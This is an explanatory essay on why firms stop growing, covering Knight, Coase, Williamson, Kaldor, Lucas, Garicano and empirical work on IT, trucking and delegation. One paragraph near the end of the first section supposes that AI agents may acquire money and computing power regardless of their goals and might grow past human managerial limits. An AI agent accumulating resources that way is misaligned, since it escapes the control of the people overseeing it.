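# Why firms do not grow without limit, and whether the same limits would hold for AI agents

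## The puzzle of limited firm size

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that covers why firms exist, how they work internally and what determines their size. Their limited size has been hard to explain. Large firms can buy more cheaply than small ones, borrow more easily and spread the cost of research over more customers, yet no firm has come close to absorbing the economy around it.

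The American economist Frank Knight described the difficulty in 1933, in a new preface to his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. A firm that takes over its rivals can raise its prices, so the prospect of monopoly gain gives every firm a motive for "continuous and unlimited expansion". Knight reasoned that some equally powerful force must make firms worse at earning money as they grow, or competition would disappear even at the boundaries between them. He doubted that economists would find a neat law behind that force, because he thought the link between a firm's size and its efficiency depended more on personality and historical accident than on general principles. The British economist Ronald Coase quoted the passage in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) and tried to show that Knight was too pessimistic.

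A made-up example shows the incentive. Suppose a product costs $20 a unit to make, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. Several firms that compete hard will push the price down to about $20, sell about 80 units between them and only cover their costs. A single owner of all the firms would charge $60, sell 40 units and make a profit of $1,600. Now suppose that merging the firms raises the cost to $30 a unit. A newcomer who can still make the product for $20 can sell it at $29, which the merged firm cannot match without a loss, and most of the monopoly gain is gone. If merging did not raise costs, the merged firm could match any newcomer's price, and it is hard to see what would stop Knight's process.

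### What a firm is and how to measure one

A firm, in the sense economists took from Coase, is an organisation in which authority rather than prices directs resources. In his example, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to, whereas in a market he would move because X paid better. By this definition, a firm grows when its managers take over a transaction that the market could have handled, and shrinks when they give one up. A carmaker that starts to sew its own seat covers has therefore grown, even if it sells no more cars.

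The boundary of a real firm is less clear than that. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) lists several competing definitions. A firm can be defined by common ownership, as a whole network, such as McDonald's and its thousands of franchisees, or as everyone within its sphere of influence. The choice can greatly change a firm's measured size. Toyota directly employed 215,000 people in 2000, but the total including its suppliers and distributors was probably more than a million. The paper defines a firm as commonly owned assets plus employees, which in practice means the incorporated company, and most published figures do the same.

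There are also four common measures of size, and they can rank the same firms very differently.

- **Sales**, or revenue, is the business press's favourite. Canbäck and colleagues call it "basically meaningless", because it doesn't show how much of the work a firm does itself. By sales, the four largest companies in the world in 1994 were Japanese trading houses, which had between 7,000 and 80,000 employees each and mostly passed on goods that others had made.
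- **Value added** is roughly sales minus whatever the firm bought from outside. It is the best measure of activity, and the only one that compares directly with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), but firms seldom publish it.
- **Assets** are what the firm owns. Records for individual American firms go back to the 1890s, so historians find them handy.
- **Employees** is the measure in more than 80 percent of academic studies, by one count that Canbäck and colleagues cite. It suits any theory in which the trouble with size comes from organising people. Its weakness is that a firm which replaces workers with machines appears to shrink.

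### Economies and diseconomies of scale

An organisation has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it gets larger, and diseconomies of scale if its average cost rises. A simple cost function contains both. Let the total cost of producing Q units be

C(Q) = F + cQ + dQ²

where F is a fixed cost such as designing the product, c is the cost of labour and materials per unit, and the last term stands for anything that grows faster than output, such as the effort of keeping everyone in step. Dividing by Q gives the average cost:

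AC(Q) = F/Q + c + dQ

The first term falls as output grows and the last one rises, so average cost is U-shaped, with its minimum at Q* = √(F/d). If F is $1 million and d is one cent, average cost is lowest at 10,000 units. If d is zero, average cost keeps falling as output grows, and the biggest producer always has an advantage. Knight's puzzle is whether d is above zero for a whole firm and, if so, why.

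The textbook U-shaped average cost curve doesn't fit the facts very well. Canbäck and colleagues point out that if there were a single best size, a growing economy would fill up with more firms of about that size. But the economist Robert Lucas observed in 1978 that existing firms expand or contract to meet most changes in demand. Without diseconomies of scale, however, the world should drift towards one global firm, and that isn't happening either. To account for both facts, Canbäck and colleagues use a curve with a long flat bottom, which earlier economists had drawn from cost data. Average cost falls until a firm reaches a modest size, stays level over a very wide range, and rises only at high output, if it rises at all. Small and large firms can therefore coexist in one industry. This curve fits what people observe, but Canbäck and colleagues admit that it doesn't explain the rise in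 cost at high output.

### A factory has a best size, but a firm can build another

A plant (a single factory, store or power station) often has a technical optimum. Past a certain size, a furnace becomes hard to heat evenly, and a bakery has to send its bread too far. But these engineering limits may not explain the upturn in a whole firm's costs.

None of this limits the firm. Say that one plant works most cheaply at an output of q*. A firm that wants twice as much can build a second plant just like the first, and a firm with n plants has a total cost of

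n × C(q*) + G(n)

where G(n) is the cost of running n plants under one management. If G grows in step with n, or more slowly, the firm can add plants forever without its average cost rising. A limit appears only if G eventually grows faster than n. So whatever holds firms back must lie in managing many plants together, and the engineering of any one of them is beside the point. The economist D. H. Robertson had seen this by 1923. In a line that Canbäck and colleagues quote, he put the size of the modern business down to the economies of "large-scale government", meaning the running of the firm, more than to those of technique.

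Retail chains are the clearest example. Walmart began in 1945 as one variety store in Newport, Arkansas, and now has more than 10,900 stores in 19 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). It has about 190 employees per store, even counting warehouse and office staff, so the typical store is a fairly small organisation. Walmart became enormous by opening thousands of them.

### Running out of customers

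Another possible explanation is that firms run out of buyers. A firm that already supplies most of the toothpaste in a country can sell more only by cutting its price on every tube. At some point the extra revenue from one more tube no longer covers the cost of making it, and the firm stops growing. Economists in the 1930s offered this explanation for why small firms survive.

Coase objected that a firm may make more than one product. A toothpaste maker can also make soap, so limited demand for toothpaste caps its output of toothpaste but not the size of the firm. He thought the same objection answered the argument from a rising cost curve, if that curve describes only one product.

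Coase argued that a firm may take on a second product even in a perfectly competitive market, where it can sell as much of the first as it likes at the going price. His example is a town surrounded by rings of land, each used by a different industry. An entrepreneur starts at a point in the middle ring and takes on more and more of the activity there. As the business spreads around the ring, each addition costs more to organise, until taking on a different product nearby in the next ring is just as cheap. From then on the firm grows across products as well as within one. Coase called this treatment incomplete, and it is, since it assumes that distance makes organising expensive. But it shows that a one-product theory can't settle how big a firm will be.

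The largest firms today have grown in this way. Amazon started as an online bookshop. In the last quarter of 2025, about a sixth of its net sales, $35.6 billion of $213.4 billion, came from Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and has little to do with retail (Amazon 2026). This was also its fastest-growing segment, with sales up 24 percent from a year earlier. Walmart has added advertising, memberships and financial services to its shops. If a firm can keep adding products, the only limit that demand sets on its size is total spending in the economy.

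### How large the largest firms are

Even the biggest firms are nowhere near that. Walmart had about 2.1 million employees on 31 January 2026, and Amazon had more than 1.5 million. UN News (2026) reports an estimate that 186 million people, or 4.9 percent of the world's labour force, are out of work this year, which implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion. Walmart therefore employs roughly one worker in 1,800.

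Amazon is now the world's largest company by sales. It overtook Walmart in Fortune's latest ranking of the world's 500 largest companies (2026), with sales of $716.9 billion in 2025 against Walmart's $713.2 billion. World output that year was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

| | Employees | Share of world labour force | Sales | Sales relative to world output |
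| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walmart | 2.1 million | 0.06% | $713.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Amazon | over 1.5 million | 0.04% | $716.9 billion | 0.6% |
| All 500 firms on Fortune's list | 70.2 million | 1.8% | $43.1 trillion | 36% |

The last column overstates the firms' share of the world economy. World output is a sum of value added, while sales include the value of everything a firm bought from its suppliers, and when one company on the list sells to another, the total counts the same goods twice. Amazon's true share must be well below 0.6 percent. The 500 companies have sales equal to more than a third of world output but employ fewer than one worker in fifty, so how concentrated the economy looks depends heavily on the measure.

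For much of the twentieth century, the largest firms in American manufacturing barely gained on the rest. Canbäck and colleagues cite one measure of concentration that went from 35 percent in 1947 to 37 percent in 1982. Large manufacturers employed 16 million people in 1979 and 11 million in 1994, while total private employment rose from 99 million to 123 million. Canbäck and colleagues take this as a sign that firm size has a limit, but that inference seems too quick. Large manufacturers' share of the sector's value added held steady from the mid-1960s to the end of the 1980s, and a firm that keeps a constant share of a growing industry is itself growing. The fall in employment could come from automation or outsourcing. These figures are evidence against a trend towards one giant firm, but they don't show that any firm had reached a maximum size.

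### A ceiling, a speed limit or a lifespan

The puzzle is hard partly because "why don't firms grow without limit?" combines three different questions. Amazon's case helps separate them. Its sales rose 12 percent in 2025 (Fortune 2026), while world output in dollars rose about 6 percent. If both rates held, Amazon's sales would equal world output in about 90 years. Nobody expects that to happen, for more than one reason.

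Amazon might reach a ceiling, a size beyond which each addition costs more than it brings in. A firm at its ceiling stays the same size however long it remains in business. Knight had this possibility in mind, and Coase's theory also describes a ceiling, since it says a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market.

Or a firm might in principle be able to reach any size, given enough years, and be limited only in how fast it can grow without damaging itself. The economist Edith Penrose took roughly this view, reasoning that experienced managers are scarce and new ones take time to train.

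A firm might also close before it has time to grow large. Suppose a firm with 100 employees grows by 10 percent every year, with no limit on its size. After a century it would have about 1.4 million employees. But if it also has a 5 percent risk of closing each year (its hazard rate), its chance of surviving the century is about one in 170. An economy full of such firms would contain very few giants, and an observer might easily conclude that some diseconomy of scale kept the rest small.

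To tell these apart, one has to follow firms over time rather than look at their sizes at a single date. Even then, the evidence is easy to misread. Twenty-four of the 500 companies on Fortune's 2026 list had not been on it the year before, so 24 others had dropped off. But a company can leave the list by shrinking, by merging or by growing more slowly than the rest.

Why firms stop growing matters for AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions on their own) because such agents may have reason to acquire money and computing power whatever their final goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the effect of agents on firm size among the open questions for economists. If firms stop growing because human managers run out of attention, software that can copy itself might grow well past that point. A limit on the speed of growth would at least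 give people time to react, and a short lifespan might end an agent's accumulation without human intervention.

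## Coase: the boundary between firm and market

Coase approached Knight's puzzle from the opposite direction, asking why firms exist at all if prices can direct workers and materials as well as the economists of his day believed. Alchian and Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), illustrate the choice between firm and market with a cabinetmaker who can either work for a lumber mill or buy his wood from a lumberman. Coase wanted to know what determines which arrangement is used.

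### What it costs to use a market

Coase's answer was that using prices costs something. Someone has to find out the relevant prices. Specialists can sell that information, which reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it. The two sides then have to negotiate a contract, and in a pure market they need a separate one for every exchange. A cabinetmaker with no employer would have to bargain with the mill, the glue supplier, the carter and the shop for each order.

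A firm replaces most of these contracts with one. The worker agrees, for a wage, to obey the entrepreneur (Coase's word for whoever directs resources in place of the price system) within certain limits, and the contract needs to state only those limits. This is most useful when the future is hard to forecast. A buyer who needs a service for several years doesn't yet know which tasks he will want done, so the two sides leave the details open and he settles them later. Coase thought this mattered much more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually specify the main points in advance.

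Coase also rejected rival explanations for why firms exist. The division of labour doesn't explain them, because prices can already coordinate specialists. Knight had argued that firms come from uncertainty, because confident people guarantee cautious ones a wage in return for directing their work. Coase replied that a person with good judgment can sell advice, or buy goods for future delivery, without managing anybody. He accepted that sales taxes make firms larger, since they fall on a sale between two firms but not on the same transfer between two departments of one firm, though he doubted that such taxes had created firms.

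### Where the firm stops

Coase asked why any market remains if organising saves money, and gave three reasons why costs inside the firm might rise as it grows. First, the entrepreneur's work may have decreasing returns, so that each extra transaction costs more to organise than the last. Second, the entrepreneur may make more mistakes, and leave workers and machines where they produce less than they could. Third, inputs may become more expensive. Some economists of the time believed that people would rather run their own small business than a department of a large one. If so, a large firm has to pay more for the same manager. Coase noted that "diminishing returns to management", a phrase economists already used, probably covered the first two reasons.

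A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much inside it as on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that each market transaction costs $50 in searching, bargaining and paperwork, and that organising the nth transaction inside the firm costs, in dollars,

10 + 0.1n

The 100th transaction costs $20 to organise within the firm, compared with $50 on the market. The 400th costs $50, so the firm should stop there, having saved about $8,000 compared with using the market for everything. If it went on to 600 transactions, its average cost would still be only about $40 and its accounts might look healthy, but each of the last 200 would have cost more than using the market. At 800 transactions, the whole saving would be gone.

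The comparison with another firm is less simple, because two separate firms still have to trade with each other. Take two firms with these costs and 100 transactions each. Each spends about $1,500 on organising. A merged firm would spend about $4,000 on the same 200 transactions, or $1,000 more than the pair, because each extra transaction costs more to organise as a firm grows. But it could also bring inside the deals that the two firms used to strike with each other, saving a little under $20 on each. The merger pays only if there are at least about 60 such deals. With fewer, the firms stay separate, even though either could organise an extra deal for much less than the $50 it costs on the market. Coase saw this apparent paradox and resolved it in the same way, by noting that one firm would have to take over everything the other does to get rid of the market transaction.

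The 0.1n term in the formula limits the firm's size. Without it, every transaction would cost $10 inside and $50 outside, and the firm would never stop growing. In reality, some transactions may always be cheaper on the market, but Coase noticed that this wouldn't produce more than one firm, because a single giant could organise all the rest. An economy can have many firms only if organising costs, or input prices, rise with the amount a firm organises.

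Coase argued that, other things equal, a firm will be larger if organising costs are low and rise slowly, if the entrepreneur makes few mistakes and doesn't make many more as the firm grows, and if larger firms pay less for inputs, or at least not much more. He expected organising costs and mistakes to increase when transactions are far apart or unlike each other, and when prices are likely to change. Growth tends to add distance and variety, since a firm usually runs out of similar work nearby.

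### The footnote on the telephone

Better communication can make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it lowers the cost of organising work within the firm more than the cost of using the market. In his main text, Coase gave the telephone and the telegraph as examples of inventions that make firms larger, because they make it cheaper to organise work across distances. He qualified this in a footnote, where he noted that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. A telephone lets a manager call a distant plant, but it also lets a buyer call five suppliers in a morning.

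The example above can show all the cases.

| Effect of the invention | Market cost | Cost of organising the nth transaction | Firm stops at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50 | 10 + 0.1n | 400 |
| Halves both costs | $25 | 5 + 0.05n | 400 |
| Halves organising costs, cuts market costs by a quarter | $37.50 | 5 + 0.05n | 650 |
| Halves market costs, cuts organising costs by a quarter | $25 | 7.5 + 0.075n | 233 |

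An invention can thus save everyone a lot of money without changing the size of firms. Its effect on firm size depends on how much it lowers the cost of organizing work inside a firm and how much it lowers the cost of using the market. The same is true of any later technology that carries or processes information, including AI.

### What computers did to firm size

Early evidence linked computers to smaller firms. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues published *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, which compared industries' investment in information technology (IT) with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average firm size tended to fall after an industry invested in IT, and the fall was largest two to three years later.

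*Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?* (2013) followed 277 manufacturers over nine years. It found that as firms grow, they have more to coordinate and so buy more IT, which lowers their coordination costs and eventually makes them smaller. Cheaper coordination inside a firm should make it grow, so the shrinking is surprising if the savings were all internal. It makes sense if dealing with suppliers became even cheaper, or if the software replaced workers.

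More recent data point the other way. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used census records on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. A firm that spent 1 percent more on IT per worker had about 0.1 percent higher sales. Its employment the following year was also higher, by about 0.06 percent, but this effect disappeared when they looked at changes over three years or more. They then tried to isolate cause from correlation by using the share of desk workers in each industry to predict IT spending. The effect on sales became larger, at about 0.65 percent, and the effect on employment was indistinguishable from zero. (I would put less weight on the larger figure, since industries full of desk workers differ from others in many ways besides their computers.)

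Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call this pattern "scale without mass". In their model, IT lets a firm copy the methods of its best branch. If the best branch makes a product for $8 and another makes it for $12, software that transfers half of the advantage lowers the second branch's cost to $10. One of their examples is Walmart, whose supply-chain systems helped it repeat the same operation in store after store. To keep the firm from opening a branch in every city, they assume that overhead rises faster and faster with the number of cities. This is the upward slope that Coase needed, but the data don't test it.

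They explain the reversal since the 1990s in Coase's terms. Early IT mainly made it cheaper to deal with outsiders, while later systems, such as company-wide databases and cloud computing, cut internal coordination costs faster. Evidence from France gives this some support. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024) estimates that falling IT prices can explain much of the change in market concentration there. In an earlier version, Lashkari and colleagues found that larger French firms use IT more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry, and argued that IT is especially useful against the organisational limits to scale.

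Trucking provides the best test of the footnote because the two effects can be separated there. A company with goods to move can use its own trucks or hire a trucking firm. Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), studied what happened when American trucks got on-board computers between 1987 and 1997. The simpler devices, trip recorders, logged how a driver had used the truck, which made employees easier to monitor. More advanced systems also sent the truck's location to a dispatcher in real time, which made it easier to find the next load. Baker and Hubbard predicted that better monitoring would favour in-house fleets, whose drivers often unload and sort cargo too, and that better coordination would favour trucking firms, which depend on keeping their trucks full.

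Both predictions held. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by an extra 20 percentage points, the share of hauls by in-house fleets rose by an extra 2 points. Moving 20 percent of trucks from trip recorders to the advanced systems raised trucking firms' share of hauls by about 3 points. The monitoring effect appeared only for cargo such as packaged food, where a driver's help with unloading is useful. Baker and Hubbard concluded that IT had led to both larger and smaller firms in trucking.

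### Why some transactions move inside

We can't tell from Coase's rule which transactions a firm will take over. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, focused on one cost of using the market, which economists now call hold-up. Say a supplier spends $10 million on a press that stamps doors for one model of car, and nobody else would pay more than $2 million for it. Before buying the press, the supplier can turn down a bad price. Afterwards, the carmaker can demand a lower one, and the supplier is better off accepting any price that leaves it more than $2 million than walking away. If the supplier expects this, it may never buy the press. The carmaker is vulnerable too, because it can't quickly find another source of doors.

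In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1988) made asset specificity central to his theory. An asset is specific to the extent that it loses value when its owner moves it to another use or user. Many suppliers may compete for the original contract, but once the winner has invested in specific assets, the buyer and supplier depend on each other. A complete contract would protect them both, but nobody can foresee every contingency, and some people will exploit the gaps. Williamson therefore expected firms to buy standard goods on the market, use long contracts with safeguards for moderately specific assets, and merge only when the assets are highly specific.

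Williamson takes a comparison from Thomas Palay's study of rail transport. Carmakers ship parts in oversized rail cars fitted with racks that hold the parts in place. The rail cars can serve any carmaker, but each rack is useful to only one. The railways originally owned both, but after problems arose over the racks, the carmakers ended up owning most of them.

Much more evidence has accumulated since. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and that the results broadly supported the theory. He was hardly neutral, but he also quoted a separate review that found "a remarkably broad empirical foundation".

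*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) reports that independent owner-drivers are more common among trucks with specialised trailers, such as those for logs. A crude version of the theory would predict more company-owned trucks. The explanation is that such a truck rarely finds a load for the return trip, so there is less to bargain over. A log trailer is also specific to logs rather than to any one customer, and only dependence on a particular partner creates a hold-up problem.

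### The charge of tautology

Critics had a more basic complaint, that Coase's theory can't be proved wrong. Whether a carmaker sews its own seat covers or buys them, one can say that the alternative must have been more expensive. Unless someone measures the two costs separately, any arrangement fits the theory. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1977 that "almost anything can be rationalized" with suitably chosen transaction costs, and Klein and colleagues called Coase's starting point a truism. The encyclopedia article *Transaction Costs* points out that Coase had been vague about what the costs were, which added to the problem. He remarked in 1972 that economists had often cited his paper but made little use of it.

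Williamson accepted much of this. He thought transaction costs deserved their bad name because researchers could find them everywhere and use them to explain anything after the fact. Showing that a cost is large proves nothing unless the cost differs between firm and market. He proposed predicting who will own what from features of a transaction that researchers can observe independently, above all asset specificity. Such predictions can fail, and Palay's study would have counted against the theory if carmakers had bought the rail cars and left the racks to the railways.

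This seems to me a good reply where researchers really do measure specificity first, but they don't always.

Coase rejected asset specificity in the 1930s because he had seen the manufacturer A. O. Smith supply car frames to the major carmakers under ordinary contracts. But General Motors had bought Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies, and Klein and colleagues attributed that purchase to hold-up. Williamson answered that frames probably require less customer-specific investment than bodies do. He may be right, but he offered this as a conjecture, and critics were objecting to the use of conjectures to defend the theory against cases that don't seem to fit it.

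The research on computers has the same weakness. When firms shrank, economists inferred that market costs had fallen more than organising costs, and when firms grew, they inferred the opposite. Baker and Hubbard's trucking study is more convincing because they worked out in advance which feature of the computers would lower which cost.

Williamson's reply mainly explains which transactions a firm takes inside, rather than how many. The results on asset specificity would still hold if a single firm owned every specialised press and rack in the economy. Predicting that a firm will stop at 400 transactions rather than 4,000 requires knowing how fast its organising costs rise as it grows. The most obvious reason they might rise is that the entrepreneur's working day stays the same length however large the firm becomes.

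## Managerial capacity as the scarce input

If a firm's average cost rises as it grows, even though it can copy its plants, there must be some input it can't double. The economist Nicholas Kaldor tried to identify that input in *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1934).

Kaldor divided the entrepreneur's work into bearing risk, supervising and coordinating. A company can spread risk over thousands of shareholders, and it can hire more foremen to check that workers do what they agreed to do. Coordinating means deciding which contracts to sign and how best to use the firm's resources, and Kaldor thought a firm couldn't expand its capacity for this in the same way. Whether to buy a second warehouse, for example, depends on what else the firm could do with the money, so a single mind has to weigh all the options. Adding directors to the board doesn't help much, since each of them still has to consider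 every option.

Suppose that doubling every input, including the coordinator, doubles a firm's output, but that doubling everything except the coordinator raises output by only 74 percent. A firm that doubles without adding a coordinator then needs 15 percent more labour and materials per unit of output. If it doubles the same way again, with the same proportional rise in output, it needs 32 percent more per unit than at the start.

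Austin Robinson, a Cambridge economist, took up the same subject three months later in *The Problem of Management and the Size of Firms* (The Economic Journal, 1934). In a 1931 book he had named five influences on the best size for a firm: technique, management, finance, marketing and the risk of fluctuations. Each may favour a different size, as *The division of labour and the firm* (2016) explains, and a firm has to reconcile them. A steelworks might need to be huge to use the best furnaces but small enough for one person to run well. Robinson was writing amid enthusiasm for "rationalisation", the merging of firms into larger and supposedly more efficient ones. *Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (2015) places him among the economists who resisted it.

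### A world with nothing to coordinate

Kaldor saw a difficulty in his own argument, which is that managerial capacity would not limit a firm whose circumstances never changed. In a chain of bakeries with the same customers, prices and recipes forever, the owner would work out the best arrangement once and never have to decide anything again. The bakers would still need supervising, but the chain could always hire more supervisors. The firm could then double everything it still needed, so its average cost need never rise.

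This is a problem for the textbook theory of long-run costs, which assumes that economic conditions have stopped changing. Kaldor concluded that under this assumption a competitive firm's size has no definite limit, and that competition would break down as firms grew.

Real firms do face change, as suppliers go bankrupt and customers change their minds. If coordination is a response to change, the limit on a firm's size depends on how quickly its surroundings change, and a firm of 10,000 people in a stable industry may need less coordination than a firm of 100 in a turbulent one. Coase likewise expected firms to be smaller where prices are likely to change. The largest firms should then be in the most stable industries. Amazon doesn't fit this pattern well, since it grew very large in online retail and cloud computing, which have both changed a lot. One firm can't refute the idea, but Amazon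 suggests that a company can find ways to cope with change on a very large scale.

### Lucas: talent sets the size

Kaldor's argument doesn't explain why one firm stops at 30 employees and another at 1,000. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained this by assuming that people differ in managerial talent. In his model, a firm is one manager together with the labour and capital she controls. A more talented manager makes all the labour and capital more productive, but her talent has less effect on each worker as the firm grows.

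A version with labour alone shows how this works. Let a firm's yearly output be

y = x n^0.8

where n is the number of employees and x is the manager's talent, in dollars. The exponent is below 1, so each extra employee adds less than the one before. If every employee earns a wage w, the manager's profit is

x n^0.8 − wn

She should hire until the last employee adds exactly his wage to output, which gives

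n = (0.8x / w)^5

If x is $100,000 and the wage is $40,000, she hires 32 people. They produce $1.6 million and cost $1.28 million, which leaves her $320,000. A manager with 10 percent more talent hires about 61 percent more people (1.1^5 times as many), or about 52, and makes about $515,000. One with twice the talent hires 1,024. Small differences in ability can thus produce very large differences in firm size and managers' earnings. The economist Luis Garicano calls this the "scale of operations effect".

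The model also determines who becomes a manager. Profit in this example is always a quarter of the wage bill, so a manager with four employees earns what she would earn in a job. Anyone who could run only a smaller firm would earn more as an employee. As a country accumulates capital, wages can rise faster than the profits of its smallest firms, so the least talented managers take jobs and the average firm gets larger. Lucas tested this on American data and found that firms had grown as incomes rose.

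The exponent determines how strongly a manager's talent affects the size of her firm. If it were 0.5, a manager with 10 percent more talent would have 21 percent more employees, and if it were 0.9, she would have 159 percent more. At 1, nothing would stop the most talented manager from outbidding everyone else for workers until she employed them all, and Knight's puzzle would return. Lucas used a power of n because only that form is consistent with Gibrat's law, the claim that a firm's expected proportional growth doesn't depend on its size. But he assumed that the exponent was below 1 rather than deriving it from anything managers do.

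He acknowledged that the model does not specify what managers do, except that "whatever managers do, some do it better than others". The model is therefore open to the same complaint that critics made about transaction costs, because if the only evidence of a manager's talent is the size of her firm, talent can explain any size after the fact.

### Garicano: passing up the hard questions

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) offers an account of what managers do. In its model, production consists of solving problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve a problem takes time and effort, and so does asking someone who already knows the answer. Teaching every worker to solve every problem would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rare ones to a manager. A bank clerk, for example, can take a deposit without help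 but calls the supervisor when a cheque looks forged.

The manager's time then limits how many workers she can supervise directly, which is her span of control. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour. If workers pass up a share q of their problems and the manager spends h hours on each, then every worker uses up hq of her hour, and

span = 1 / (hq)

If each worker meets one problem an hour and takes 10 percent of them to a manager, who spends half an hour on each, her span is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1), or 20 workers. In an eight-hour day, they meet 160 problems and bring her 16, which take her eight hours.

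The firm can choose how much its workers know. If the manager's time costs $100 an hour, each question costs $50. Each time the firm trains workers to halve the share of problems they pass up to the manager, it spends another $3.50 per worker per hour, because the remaining problems are rarer and take more learning to cover. Going from 20 to 10 percent saves $5 an hour in questions, which is more than the training costs. Going from 10 to 5 percent saves only $2.50, so the firm should stop at about 10 percent.

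A telephone and a good manual would change this firm in different ways. Suppose the telephone halves the time the manager spends on each question. At first the manager can supervise 40 workers instead of 20. But each question now costs only $25, so it no longer pays to train workers enough to cut the share of problems they ask about from 20 to 10 percent. The firm trains them less, they ask twice as often, and the manager can again supervise only 20. If the manual instead halves the cost of training, it becomes worth teaching workers to solve all but 5 percent of their problems themselves, and the manager can supervise 40.

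| | Time per question | Share passed up | Span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 30 minutes | 10% | 20 |
| Cheaper communication | 15 minutes | 20% | 20 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 30 minutes | 5% | 40 |

Decisions therefore move up to the manager when communication gets easier, and down to the workers when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. The exact spans depend on this simple set-up. In Garicano's full model, managers also choose how much to learn, and easier communication can widen their spans too, because each manager's knowledge serves more people. Workers still make fewer decisions as communication gets easier. AI can both relay questions and answer them, so it could move decisions either way.

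In American law firms, a partner can leave routine work to associates and concentrate on the hard parts. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated the value of such a hierarchy by fitting a related model to data on lawyers' earnings and how their offices were organised. They estimated that hierarchies raise the legal industry's output by at least 30 percent. This figure depends on the model being roughly right, because nobody observed the same lawyers working without a hierarchy.

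### Firms that run out of brothers

If managers' time limits the size of firms, firms that can't delegate should stay small. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) studied 17 family-owned firms around Mumbai that wove cotton cloth in 20 plants. In every firm, only members of the owning family held senior positions, because the owners were afraid of theft. They worried, for instance, that an outsider in charge of buying would overpay a friend for yarn and take a kickback.

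Each plant therefore needed a trusted relative, in practice a man, to run it. The number of male family members was by far the best predictor of a firm's size. All the largest firms had several brothers in the family, while the best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons. This also helps explain how badly run firms survived, since well-run firms couldn't expand enough to drive them out.

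Bloom and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they paid a consulting firm to spend five months with a randomly chosen group of plants. The firm spent the first month diagnosing problems and the other four helping managers introduce standard methods of quality control, stock-keeping and planning. The remaining plants got only the month of diagnosis. In the final version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues reported that the new methods raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and that within three years the firms that adopted them had opened more plants. Better records also let owners monitor their plant managers, which made the owners more willing to delegate.

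The limit on growth seems to have loosened once owners could see what their managers were doing, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on productivity. The experiment randomly assigned management methods, but not how many brothers an owner had or how much he trusted his managers. Higher profits could also have paid for new plants even if owners had delegated no more than before. The sample was small too, with seventeen firms in one industry.

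*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years later the plants had dropped about half of the methods they had adopted. The gap between the two groups was still 19.7 percentage points, according to a World Bank blog post by one of the researchers. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a method were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time. Even in these fairly small firms, the directors' time was scarce, and a new manager didn't automatically make up for the loss of the old one.

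### How much delegation matters for a whole economy

Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2020), in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, compared manufacturing in India and the United States to examine how much the same problem explains why Indian firms are small. They use "outside managers" to mean managers who are paid employees rather than owners or unpaid relatives.

| | United States | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
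| Average employees per plant | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| Share of workers in plants with at least 100 employees | 65.5% | 18.6% |
| Outside managers as a share of employees | 12.5% | 1.65% |

These figures don't show whether difficulty delegating keeps Indian firms small. It may, or something else may keep them small, and they have few managers as a result. In India, managers make up 0.2 percent of employees in firms with fewer than five people and 14.7 percent in firms with more than 1,000, so a country full of tiny firms would have few managers even if delegation were easy.

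To separate the two explanations, Akcigit and colleagues built a model in which an owner has a fixed amount of time to divide among her products. If she has n products and no outside managers, her profit is proportional to

n^(1−σ)

where σ measures how much management matters. They estimated σ at about 0.47, partly from the results of the Mumbai experiment, so doubling the number of products raises profit by only about 45 percent. Past a certain size, hiring managers becomes worthwhile. From then on each new product adds the same amount of profit as the last, and the owner's time no longer holds the firm back. The easier it is to delegate, the sooner a firm reaches that point.

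Akcigit and colleagues then fitted the model to each country separately, letting Indian firms differ from American ones in other ways too, such as how easily they can expand. The small size of Indian firms didn't fully explain India's shortage of managers. If Indian firms had delegated as American firms do, but kept their own patterns of growth and survival, outside managers would have made up about 5 percent of employees instead of 1.65 percent. The researchers concluded that the same manager is about half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one.

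In the model built by Akcigit and colleagues, the average Indian firm would be only about 4 percent larger if Indian firms could delegate as well as American ones. Indian levels of delegation would shrink the average American firm by about 14 percent. The effect is smaller in India because most new Indian firms have no potential to grow, and an owner with two employees has little use for a professional manager. Even so, the researchers attributed 11 percent of the gap in income per person between the two countries to poor delegation.

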